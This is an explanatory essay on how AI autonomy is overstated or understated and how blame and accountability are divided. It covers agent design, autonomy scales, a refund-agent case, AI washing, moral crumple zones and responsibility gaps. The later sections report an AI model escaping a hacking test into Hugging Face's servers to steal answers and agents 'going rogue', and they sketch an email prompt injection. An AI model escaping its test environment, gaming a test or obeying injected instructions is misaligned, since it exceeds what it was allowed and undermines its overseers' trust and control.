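# Overstated and understated AI autonomy: who is held responsible and what the public believes

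## What it means to say that an AI acted on its own

An AI system is autonomous to the degree that it sets its own goals, chooses how to pursue them and acts without a person's approval. When firms, governments and news media report that an AI "decided" something or was "only a tool", they are making a claim about its autonomy. Courts, employers and the public rely on these reports to decide who should be held responsible for a mistake and what to change afterwards.

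"Autonomous" also has an older, more demanding meaning. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that computer scientists call a system autonomous when it carries out operations without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant mean that a rational being can give itself moral law. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system can do this. Calling a system highly autonomous in the computer scientists' sense doesn't require settling whether it has a will or a conscience.

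### The parts of an AI agent

Most recent claims that an AI acted on its own concern AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans a step, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, then repeats this until it finishes the task or needs something from a person.

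The guide lists four parts of an agent. The model supplies the reasoning. The "harness" is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule that the agent must flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or accounting software; without them it can read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. Permissions apply to all four parts. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and might let the agent read a calendar freely but require a click before it sends an invitation.

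Different people usually control the model, its instructions and its task. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it to work in a product or organisation, and normally writes the instructions and chooses the tools and permissions. The user gives the agent its task. The victim, if there is one, may never have dealt with the system. These roles can overlap, since one firm can be both developer and deployer, and some products let the user set the permissions.

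### Four questions about autonomy

The claim that an AI "acted on its own" combines four questions that can have different answers: who set the goal, who chose the means, who granted the permissions, and who could have stopped it.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment on blame that used three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The headline "AI hacks banks" would be true of all three, but they differ in whether the user or the system chooses the goal and the means. In the low-agency version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the medium version, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses to hack. In the high version, the system decides for itself to seek influence, concludes that it needs money, and hacks the accounts to get it.

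How much an AI system is permitted to do on its own is separate from how capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and argue that developers can set it deliberately. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised, though it can do little harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also distinguish autonomy from "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its surroundings.

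Both papers propose scales of autonomy, but the scales differ. Feng and colleagues have five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have six, from no autonomy to full autonomy, which they adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes another scale, on which a level 3 AI is a "collaborator", or equal partner. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent takes the initiative and the user advises. A firm that reports "level 3 autonomy" therefore tells readers little unless it names the scale.

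The best figures on how often users stop an AI system come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users relied less on approving actions in advance, but they could still step in and did so more often than newcomers, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which means that nobody can determine it from the model alone.

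A person may have formal authority to stop the system but be unable to do so in practice. Medsker and Virmani count human oversight as genuine only if the person knows what the agent proposes and why, has time to judge it, and has a veto that the software enforces.

### What "responsible" can mean

The answers to the four questions do not by themselves determine who is responsible, because "responsible" can mean at least four things: having caused the outcome, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, or having to answer questions and put things right.

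Saying that an AI caused an outcome is the broadest claim. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. A cause need not be the main one, and it can be a person, a machine or a storm.

According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame for causing a result only if they could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

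Compensation has its own rules. To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm the duty covered. But an employer may have to pay for a wrong committed by an employee. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible like this without having contributed to the cause.

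Having to answer is the easiest to trigger. van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, imagine that you suddenly slap the person you are talking to. That person may properly ask why. If it turns out that you had a seizure, blame falls away, but the question was still a fair one, since all it needed was a reasonable suspicion that you were in control. And if the slap hurt, you should help and perhaps call a doctor, seizure or not. (Van de Poel and Sand file that last duty under liability. In an organisation, putting things right also includes mending the process that failed, which is a different job from paying.)

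Porter and colleagues report that no legal system currently treats an AI system as a legal person and that most philosophers deny that it is a moral agent. On their account, an AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks, but it cannot deserve blame or owe money.

### A refund agent that pays out $40,000

An invented case illustrates these terms. An online shop sells goods for independent makers and takes each refund out of the maker's balance. The shop's manager has an AI agent settle return requests under a written policy that gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, or 90 days if they bought it in the November sale. At first the agent can pay refunds of up to $200, and staff handle anything larger.

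To clear a backlog, the manager raises the limit to $500 and asks that refunds above $200 still require staff approval. The engineer who changes the limit leaves out the approval step. The model also misreads the policy and applies the 90-day period to every purchase. Over five days, it pays 40 refunds of $100 and 80 of $450 that customers were not due, a total of $40,000. Staff can pause the agent at any time, but the manager checks the totals only once a week.

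The table lists each choice and the wrong refunds that would have remained if that choice alone had been different. This assumes staff would have read the policy correctly.

| Who chose | The choice | Wrong refunds otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Let the agent settle return requests | None, but staff would have had to decide every request |
| Manager | Raised the limit from $200 to $500 | $4,000 |
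| Engineer | Left out approval for refunds above $200 | $4,000 |
| Manager | Checked totals weekly and not daily | $8,000 |
| Model | Applied the 90-day period to every purchase | None |

People made four of these choices and the model made one, which it repeated 120 times. The sums in the last column can't be used to divide the loss into shares. Excluding the decision to use an agent at all, reversing each of the other four choices on its own would have saved $36,000, $36,000, $32,000 and $40,000. Those savings add up to $144,000, but the loss was $40,000. They overlap because each choice was a cause, and most of the damage would not have happened without all of them.

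The four questions have fairly clear answers here. The manager set the goal. The model chose the means, but only by judging which requests met the policy. Between them, the manager and the engineer allowed it to pay up to $500 without human review, though the manager did not know that review would be skipped. Staff could have stopped the model but had no occasion to do so.

Responsibility is divided differently, and the engineer probably deserves some of the blame for leaving out a check that the manager had asked for. The manager is easier to excuse for the missing check than for looking at the totals only once a week. The shop very likely owes the makers their $40,000, however much blame its employees deserve. It also has to explain itself to the makers and put the approval step back. The makers could fairly question the model's developer too, even before anyone knows whether the model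 was at fault.

Reporters overstate an AI's autonomy when they say the system did more by itself than the record shows, and understate it when they say it did less. The headline "Rogue AI gives away $40,000 of small sellers' money" would overstate it, because the agent didn't break through any limit and was doing the job the manager gave it. A shop that believed the headline might replace the model but still leave $500 payments unchecked, so the next model's mistakes could go through too.

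The shop's press office might prefer to understate the AI's role by saying, "A configuration error by our staff led to incorrect refunds." Staff did make that error, but if the shop fixed only the settings, the model would still misread the policy and the shop would keep paying eight wrong $100 refunds a day.

An accurate version would be: "The shop's AI agent misread the returns policy and paid $40,000 in refunds that customers were not due. A manager had raised its limit, an engineer had left out the approval step for larger refunds, and nobody checked the totals for five days." This version states both the model's own mistake and the human decisions that contributed to the loss. Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that incident reports should name the human decisions behind an AI's permissions whenever they cite "autonomous behavior".

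### The two senses of "AI washing"

People may also overstate AI's role to sell a product or to excuse themselves, and the term "AI washing" now covers both. It echoes "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a firm's care for the environment. According to TechSpot, critics first used it for vendors who marketed their products as "AI-powered". PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers with making fraudulent claims about their use of AI. A related term, "agent washing", now describes vendors whose "agents" are not really agents.

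In its newer sense, "AI washing" means blaming AI for job cuts that a firm had other reasons to make. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI is also displacing some workers, Fortune reported. By November, unions and experts were making the same accusation in Australia, saying that large companies increasingly cited AI as they cut jobs and moved work abroad (Jose and Chen, 2026, *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*).

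The refund shop would be AI washing its product if it advertised "fully autonomous refunds" while staff approved every payment. It would be AI washing dismissals if it dismissed half its support staff because sales had fallen but gave the agent as the reason. The slogan would also be a symbolic claim of autonomy, which is a title, signature, slogan or headline that presents an AI system as acting on its own, however the work is actually divided.

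Scholars and lawyers who agree on the facts of such a case can still interpret them differently, in three main ways. The first view is that claims of autonomy hide the people involved, both those who made the decisions and the worker nearest the machine, who takes the blame for them (the "moral crumple zone"). The second is that AI systems sometimes act in ways nobody chose or could have foreseen, which may leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person fairly deserves blame. The third, the legal view, is that the law should hold a person or a firm responsible whatever the machine did.

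## The view that claims of autonomy hide people

When a firm says that "the algorithm decided", people tend to stop asking who bought the algorithm, who set it up and who gave it authority. Writers who argue that claims of autonomy hide people think this happens often and usually suits those in charge. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made this argument about ordinary software in the 1990s, and later writers have applied similar ideas to plane crashes, teacher dismissals and the behaviour of AI agents.

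### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

In "Computing and Accountability" (1994), which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*, Nissenbaum worried that as computers took over more work, there would be more harms that nobody answered for. The article opens with a classroom example of accountability. A spitball hits the teacher in the ear, and when she threatens to punish the whole class, a boy in the back row raises his hand. He may have been aiming at someone else, or his classmates may have egged him on. Those details affect what punishment he deserves, but he has made himself accountable by raising his hand.

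Nissenbaum, too, treats carelessness as enough for blame. For example, Robert Morris did not intend the bug that caused his "Internet Worm" to do widespread damage, but few people excused him on that ground.

Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, updated these barriers for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

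Nissenbaum called one barrier "many hands". Teams build most software, often partly from other people's code, and the person who makes a bad decision is often not the one whose action directly causes the harm. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known incidents between 1985 and 1987, and three patients died. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say who should answer for the harm. Machine learning involves even more people. One group may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it, and all three may be building on another company's model. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing a harm through these stages is a solvable technical problem.

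Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a fact of life. If every program has bugs, a programmer can pass off a careless mistake as bad luck. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because even a good model makes errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, which would be wrong about 600 times in 10,000 scans. Its developers can tell a patient whose tumour it missed that the system is performing as promised. If the patient objects that an overall error rate doesn't explain this mistake, the developers can call it a bug. Either way, they avoid saying that people decided 94% accuracy was good enough.

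Blaming the computer is the barrier closest to today's claims about autonomous AI. Like a bullet, a computer can help to cause a death without intending anything. Nissenbaum thought people were still tempted to blame computers because computers now do jobs that responsible people used to do, so the blame seems to pass to the machine with the job. Cooper and colleagues add that developers can blame chance. Training the same model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours, and a developer can blame a missed tumour on that randomness.

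The remaining barrier is "ownership without liability". Software firms claim strong rights over their products but disclaim responsibility for them in licences and terms of service. Some cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues say firms also make a scapegoat of the human user, and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

### The moral crumple zone

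*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, an operator with limited control over the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology.

In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet the blocked pipe that led to the accident had been causing trouble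 for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

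Elish found the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency.

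Elish's argument allows that these people made mistakes. The operators shut off the pumps, the pilots had enough height to recover, and the safety driver may have been watching a video. The dispute is over whether their jobs gave them a fair chance to avoid those mistakes. Elish's best evidence is decades of research showing that people who mostly watch a machine lose skill and attention, and then perform badly when they suddenly have to take control. The headlines are weaker evidence, since Elish chose a few famous accidents and did not measure how often reporters blame the operator.

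Elish herself offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" and did not blame the technicians. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine was failing. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident, and where the operator could see that something was wrong.

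### Blaming the machine and blaming the operator

Scapegoating a computer exaggerates its part in the harm and shields the humans in charge. People make the opposite mistake when they treat the operator as a crumple zone, playing down the system's part and punishing whoever was closest to it.

Suppose the refund shop had required a clerk to approve every refund, and the agent proposed 400 in an eight-hour day. The clerk would have 72 seconds for each. If $40,000 went out by mistake, the shop could say "our AI malfunctioned", which would protect the manager who put the agent to work. Or it could say "a member of staff approved the payments", which would protect both the manager and the agent. An investigator could detect scapegoating of the agent by asking who gave it its authority, and a crumple zone by asking what the clerk could see and how much time the clerk had.

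Medsker and Virmani argue that firms often build this kind of crumple zone in advance. A human review step gives a firm a legal defence and a person to blame, even if the reviewer has no real chance of stopping a mistake. They interpret Amazon's "user error" explanation for an outage involving its AI coding tool in the same way.

Users can be blamed too. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticise AI firms that design chatbots to sound confident and then add a small warning to check important information. They accept that users sometimes deserve blame, as lawyers do when they cite invented cases in court. But they argue that public attention is limited, so a focus on careless users tends to crowd out discussion of what firms and governments should change.

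### Agency laundering

People in charge can also hide behind a process while telling the literal truth. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the power to do it but fears the anger of colleagues who teach the subject, and so appoints a committee that is certain to vote to abolish the subject. When the colleagues complain, the chair truthfully replies that the committee decided, which stops them from asking for the chair's own reasons.

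Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", after the way criminals mix illegal income with legal income to hide where it came from. On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or a machine) is partly the cause of what happens there.
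3. It presents that other thing as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who expects the same vote, but sets up the committee because they are committed to democratic decisions, only has to explain why they delegated.

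Rubel and colleagues conclude that Houston's school district met all five conditions. In 2012 the district began using a private company's software to rate teachers by their students' test results. Over the first three years, the district removed 20% to 25% of the teachers the software rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct errors because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is different from measuring how much a particular teacher contributed to it.

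Using an algorithm is not in itself laundering. A Wisconsin judge sentencing Eric Loomis consulted a program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. The court also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long. Rubel and colleagues do not count the case as laundering because judges still have to explain their sentences.

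Rubel and colleagues count only one of two Uber practices as laundering: its messages about "surge" fares. The app told drivers when to expect these higher fares, which drew in more drivers and so made the fares less likely, but Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market set the price. The app also reminded drivers how close they were to their own earnings goals, and the company openly described this as a way to keep them working.

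### Hidden workers

Claims of autonomy can hide people who have little power. The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for work that looks automated but still depends on people, often badly paid or unpaid. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019) describes workers who do small tasks behind services that appear to run by themselves. US authorities have accused the shopping app Nate and the restaurant technology firm Presto of concealing such work.

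Medsker and Virmani use Gray and Suri's research to extend Elish's idea that operators take the blame after a failure. They point out that data labellers, content moderators and junior operators also prevent many failures by correcting systems day after day, while the AI gets credit for being reliable. When these workers report an error, the firm uses the report to train the system but does not treat it as a professional judgement. Medsker and Virmani call this "epistemic injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for denying people credibility because of their social position.

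Hidden human work undermines a claim of autonomy more when people do it while the system is running than when they did it beforehand. A system is not taking orders on its own if a worker reads each customer's order and types it in. But if workers labelled examples months ago and the trained system now runs unattended, it does act without anyone's approval, though the workers still deserve credit and decent pay.

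### The argument about language

Recent versions of the view focus on the words people use for AI. Medsker and Virmani argue that people confuse the engineering and moral senses of "autonomous", a category mistake like asking whether one number is heavier than another. As a result, "autonomous behaviour" sounds like a complete explanation. If an agent deletes a company's live system, investigators who accept that explanation may never ask who set the agent's permissions, designed its training or authorised its use.

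In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr objects to humanising language more broadly. Words such as "intelligent", "hallucinating" and "companion" attribute human qualities to tools, although people do not usually call industrial machines "strong" for lifting more than a person can. Some people sincerely believe that AI has these qualities. At a workshop Wasserziehr hosted, for example, a participant with an "AI boyfriend" became hostile when speakers doubted that current systems are conscious. Wasserziehr argues that the more people humanise AI, the more easily its creators can dodge responsibility.

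These arguments give good reason not to treat a machine as deserving blame, but they do not make every use of "autonomous" misleading. An agent may have worked for hours without anyone approving its actions, and an investigator needs to know that. The word is misleading when a firm uses it instead of explaining the human decisions that allowed the agent to work that way.

### Harms that nobody chose or foresaw

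Medsker and Virmani also make the stronger claim that what looks like a system's decision is "always, on inspection" the result of objectives, constraints and options that people chose. This goes too far, because someone who gives a system a goal and some permissions has not chosen, or even imagined, everything it might do with them. If nobody chose or foresaw a harmful act, calling the system autonomous may not hide anyone.

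The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004. One of his examples is an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. The toy's rules changed as it ran, so on Matthias's account nobody had enough control over it to be responsible. Rubel and colleagues reply that Matthias considers too narrow a set of actions. They imagine that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a small child over. The manufacturer would be responsible for that decision, even if no one could have predicted the movement that hurt the child. If it said only that machine learning is unpredictable, it would be laundering its agency.

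Rubel and colleagues make a similar argument about Facebook. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people by antisemitic interests, and suggested extra categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use. They accept this, but point out that Facebook chose to sell advertising with as little human monitoring as possible, and could explain that choice.

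The reply explains well who must answer questions, but it does not settle who deserves blame. A firm that deploys an unpredictable system deserves blame if it knew, or could reasonably have found out, that the system might well cause the general kind of harm that occurred, even if it did not foresee the exact act. Morris did not foresee the bug in the worm, but releasing a program that spreads through other people's computers was plainly risky. Rubel and colleagues accept the same limit in saying that Facebook's moral responsibility depends on how far it could reasonably have known about the potential for misuse.

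Suppose, though, that the toy's manufacturer had tested it thoroughly, limited its speed and warned parents honestly, and it still hurt a child in a way no test had suggested. The manufacturer would have to explain its decision to sell the toy, and it would have a good explanation. Blaming it anyway would repeat the mistake Elish describes, by holding someone at fault for what they could not control. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such cases occur. For harms without fault, Nissenbaum favours strict liability, under which the owner of an escaped circus tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. The manufacturer would likewise have to compensate the child's family, without anyone having to show that it deserved blame.

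## The view that the systems do act beyond what anyone chose

A firm can also mislead people by calling a capable AI agent "just a tool". When a hammer injures someone, investigators look at the person who swung it. But an agent picks its own steps, which may include some that no manager, engineer or user wanted or imagined. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking skills and into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers. The security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that nobody told the model to do this, and that a filter for bad instructions would not have helped "because the instructions were fine". Investigators who assume that a tool only does what people make it do may correct a setting and leave the model's tendency to take such steps unchanged.

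Chatbots raise this problem less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on what it writes, while an agent can cause harm directly. This view requires only that people's decisions left open what the system would do, and the system need not have a mind.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical version of the view is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles are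 not supposed to explode.

Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that no one is responsible and that society bears the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common, for five reasons:

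1. Programmers lose control over their products as programming methods advance. They can inspect every line of ordinary code, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly.
2. A machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, in place of a fixed program.
3. To adapt to new situations, a machine has to keep learning while people use it, and a machine that learns by trial and error will make mistakes.
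4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them, or stands in for an expert who is not available.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs that people could check are unable to do the same jobs.

If this is true, more and more harm will come from behaviour that nobody controlled. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the maker or operator for that harm, so morality and law need another way to deal with it.

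One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias does not accept statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error in one of them.

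This step is doubtful because people can deserve blame for taking a known risk even if they could not foresee the exact harm, as with Morris's worm. A manufacturer that knows its lifts strand someone every week is at fault if it could easily have fixed them. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter.

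The five reasons also fit today's AI agents unevenly. Language models are much larger networks than those of 2004, and their developers still cannot tell from the networks what they have learned. But most do not keep learning while people use them, because their internal numbers stay fixed after training. Their surroundings affect them in another way. The computer scientist Aanjhan Ranganathan explains in Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* that a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. If a user asks it to summarise an email, it may obey an instruction in the email to forward the message to every contact.

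The claim that people cannot supervise these systems is often too strong. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent helping someone research the economic effects of AI, with the same model and tools at different levels of autonomy. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. In a more autonomous version, the agent writes the plan, but the user reviews it and can pause the work. A developer who offers only a version that runs alone has chosen not to spend the time and money that closer supervision would require.

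Even where a risky machine is necessary, the people who use it may have control over it and a good justification for using it. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it prefer false alarms to missed tumours. A clinic that used it could defend that decision to a patient who had a false alarm, and its defence would depend on having known the risk.

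### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard disagrees with pessimists who want to halt work on AI systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. But a flexible practice may still leave no one who can fairly be blamed in a particular case, and Matthias's argument requires only that some such cases exist.

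Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has been too narrow. They call Matthias's problem a gap in culpability, such as when nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a car crash, and they add three more. A gap in moral accountability arises when, for example, a doctor cannot explain to a patient why a system led to a diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when a government relies on private firms' systems and citizens cannot find out why it made a decision. A gap in active responsibility arises if engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits of AI and overlook their duty to prevent harm.

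These gaps need different solutions. Software that explains its diagnoses would help the doctor answer the patient, but it would not make an engineer care about safety. The culpability gap also does not depend on machines that learn, since large bureaucracies and companies already had the problem of many hands. A self-driving car can involve its driver, its manufacturer, two software firms, other drivers whose trips supply data, and the agencies that set the rules. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if all of them can fairly avoid blame, they will have less reason to prevent future crashes.

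Others argue that people can be responsible without having had control. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener claims that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility, where being responsible means having to answer for a harm. On this account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything right. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to treat the death as nothing to do with the driver. The parents can demand to know what happened and what care the driver took.

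Kiener's reason is that a duty does not disappear when someone fails to achieve its purpose. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed owes the family the next best thing, which includes an honest explanation. Kiener argues that if software had been driving the lorry, many people would owe the family an explanation, possibly including the engineers, the testers, the officials who checked that the software met the rules, and the user.

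Kiener requires more than van de Poel and Sand did in the case of the slap, where it was fair to ask for an explanation because other people were suspicious. Kiener's lorry driver owes the family an answer even when everyone knows that the driver was not at fault. Matthias used "responsible" both for people who should explain themselves and for people who deserve resentment or praise. Kiener's view is a good reply to the first half of that argument, but it does not show that anyone deserves resentment. The number of people who must answer also depends on how indirect a cause can be and still count, since a tester contributes to a crash much less directly than a driver does.

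John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because some decisions force people to sacrifice one important thing for another and a machine could spare them the burden of choosing. Managers who want to avoid answering for an unpopular decision would also welcome that relief, so Danaher's argument needs a way to tell a tragic choice from agency laundering.

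### Predicting an agent by its goals

People often say that an AI agent "wants", "tries" or "decides" to do something. They can defend these words as the best way to predict what it will do, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, you assume it will do what its maker built it to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

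Dennett used a chess computer as an example. Hardly anyone could predict its next move by tracing its code, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. The intentional stance is worth taking only when it improves predictions. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help, because we already know that lecterns don't move.

For an AI agent, the improvement can be large. Engineers who assume that an agent in a test "wants" the highest possible score will expect it to look for the answers as well as work on the problems, so they will check every route by which it could reach the answers. Engineers who think of it as a program for doing hacking exercises have less reason to check. The stance can also mislead them, because a language model, unlike a chess computer that plays to win in every game, may drop its task after reading one sentence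 in an email. Engineers can test how far to trust a description of an agent's goal by rewording the task, or blocking one route to the goal, and seeing whether the agent still pursues it.

Dennett went further and held that a system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs, but people can use the stance without accepting that. Staufer and colleagues use words such as "pursue" and "choose" only as shorthand for what a program does, and warn that the words may mislead readers.

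### The dispute over "going rogue"

Many readers will not know that such words are shorthand, and others besides Wasserziehr object to them. Fortune (2026) quoted Anil Seth, a professor who studies the brain and consciousness, as saying that human-like language such as "going rogue" makes it harder to control AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that it can become less clear who is responsible when laws describe tools as "making" important decisions.

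The computer scientist Cal Newport objects in more detail in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (August 2026). He traces the behaviour of that summer's hacking agents to their basic loop, in which the harness tries to carry out whatever step the language model generates. In his view, the model produces text that is plausible given its training, which is different from text that respects human norms. Stealing the answers is a plausible next step in a hacking test, but a junior engineer would not do it because they would understand that the point was to test the server's security.

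Newport compares these systems to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars in the street, people would say it was foolish to attach something dangerous to an unpredictable animal, not that the dog had gone rogue. Newport therefore calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give such a system hacking tools and leave it running for days without checking on it.

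That is a strong case for blaming the firms, and it fits Rubel and colleagues' point that a firm can be responsible for deploying an unpredictable system. But even in Newport's comparison, the dog did something its owner did not want, and it would still jump fences if the owner took off the weedwhacker.

Newport's explanation of the models is less convincing. Developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, so an agent may take a shortcut because shortcuts earned rewards in training, rather than because it sounded plausible. Newport mentions later training but considers it too crude to teach human norms. The essay also contrasts these agents with Tesla's driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, because nobody fears they will go rogue. But each does only one narrow job, so their record is little evidence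 of whether a different design would keep a general-purpose agent under control.

Bruce Schneier agrees that the agents are not malicious but is less troubled by the phrase. He said in an interview with Northeastern University that people could use it, though he preferred "genial genie behavior". The reporter took this as a partial defence of the label. A genie in a folk tale grants a wish exactly as worded, even if the person meant something else. Similarly, an agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. Schneier and Raghavan call the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient", and want developers to measure it. They say none of the dozens of existing benchmarks measures it.

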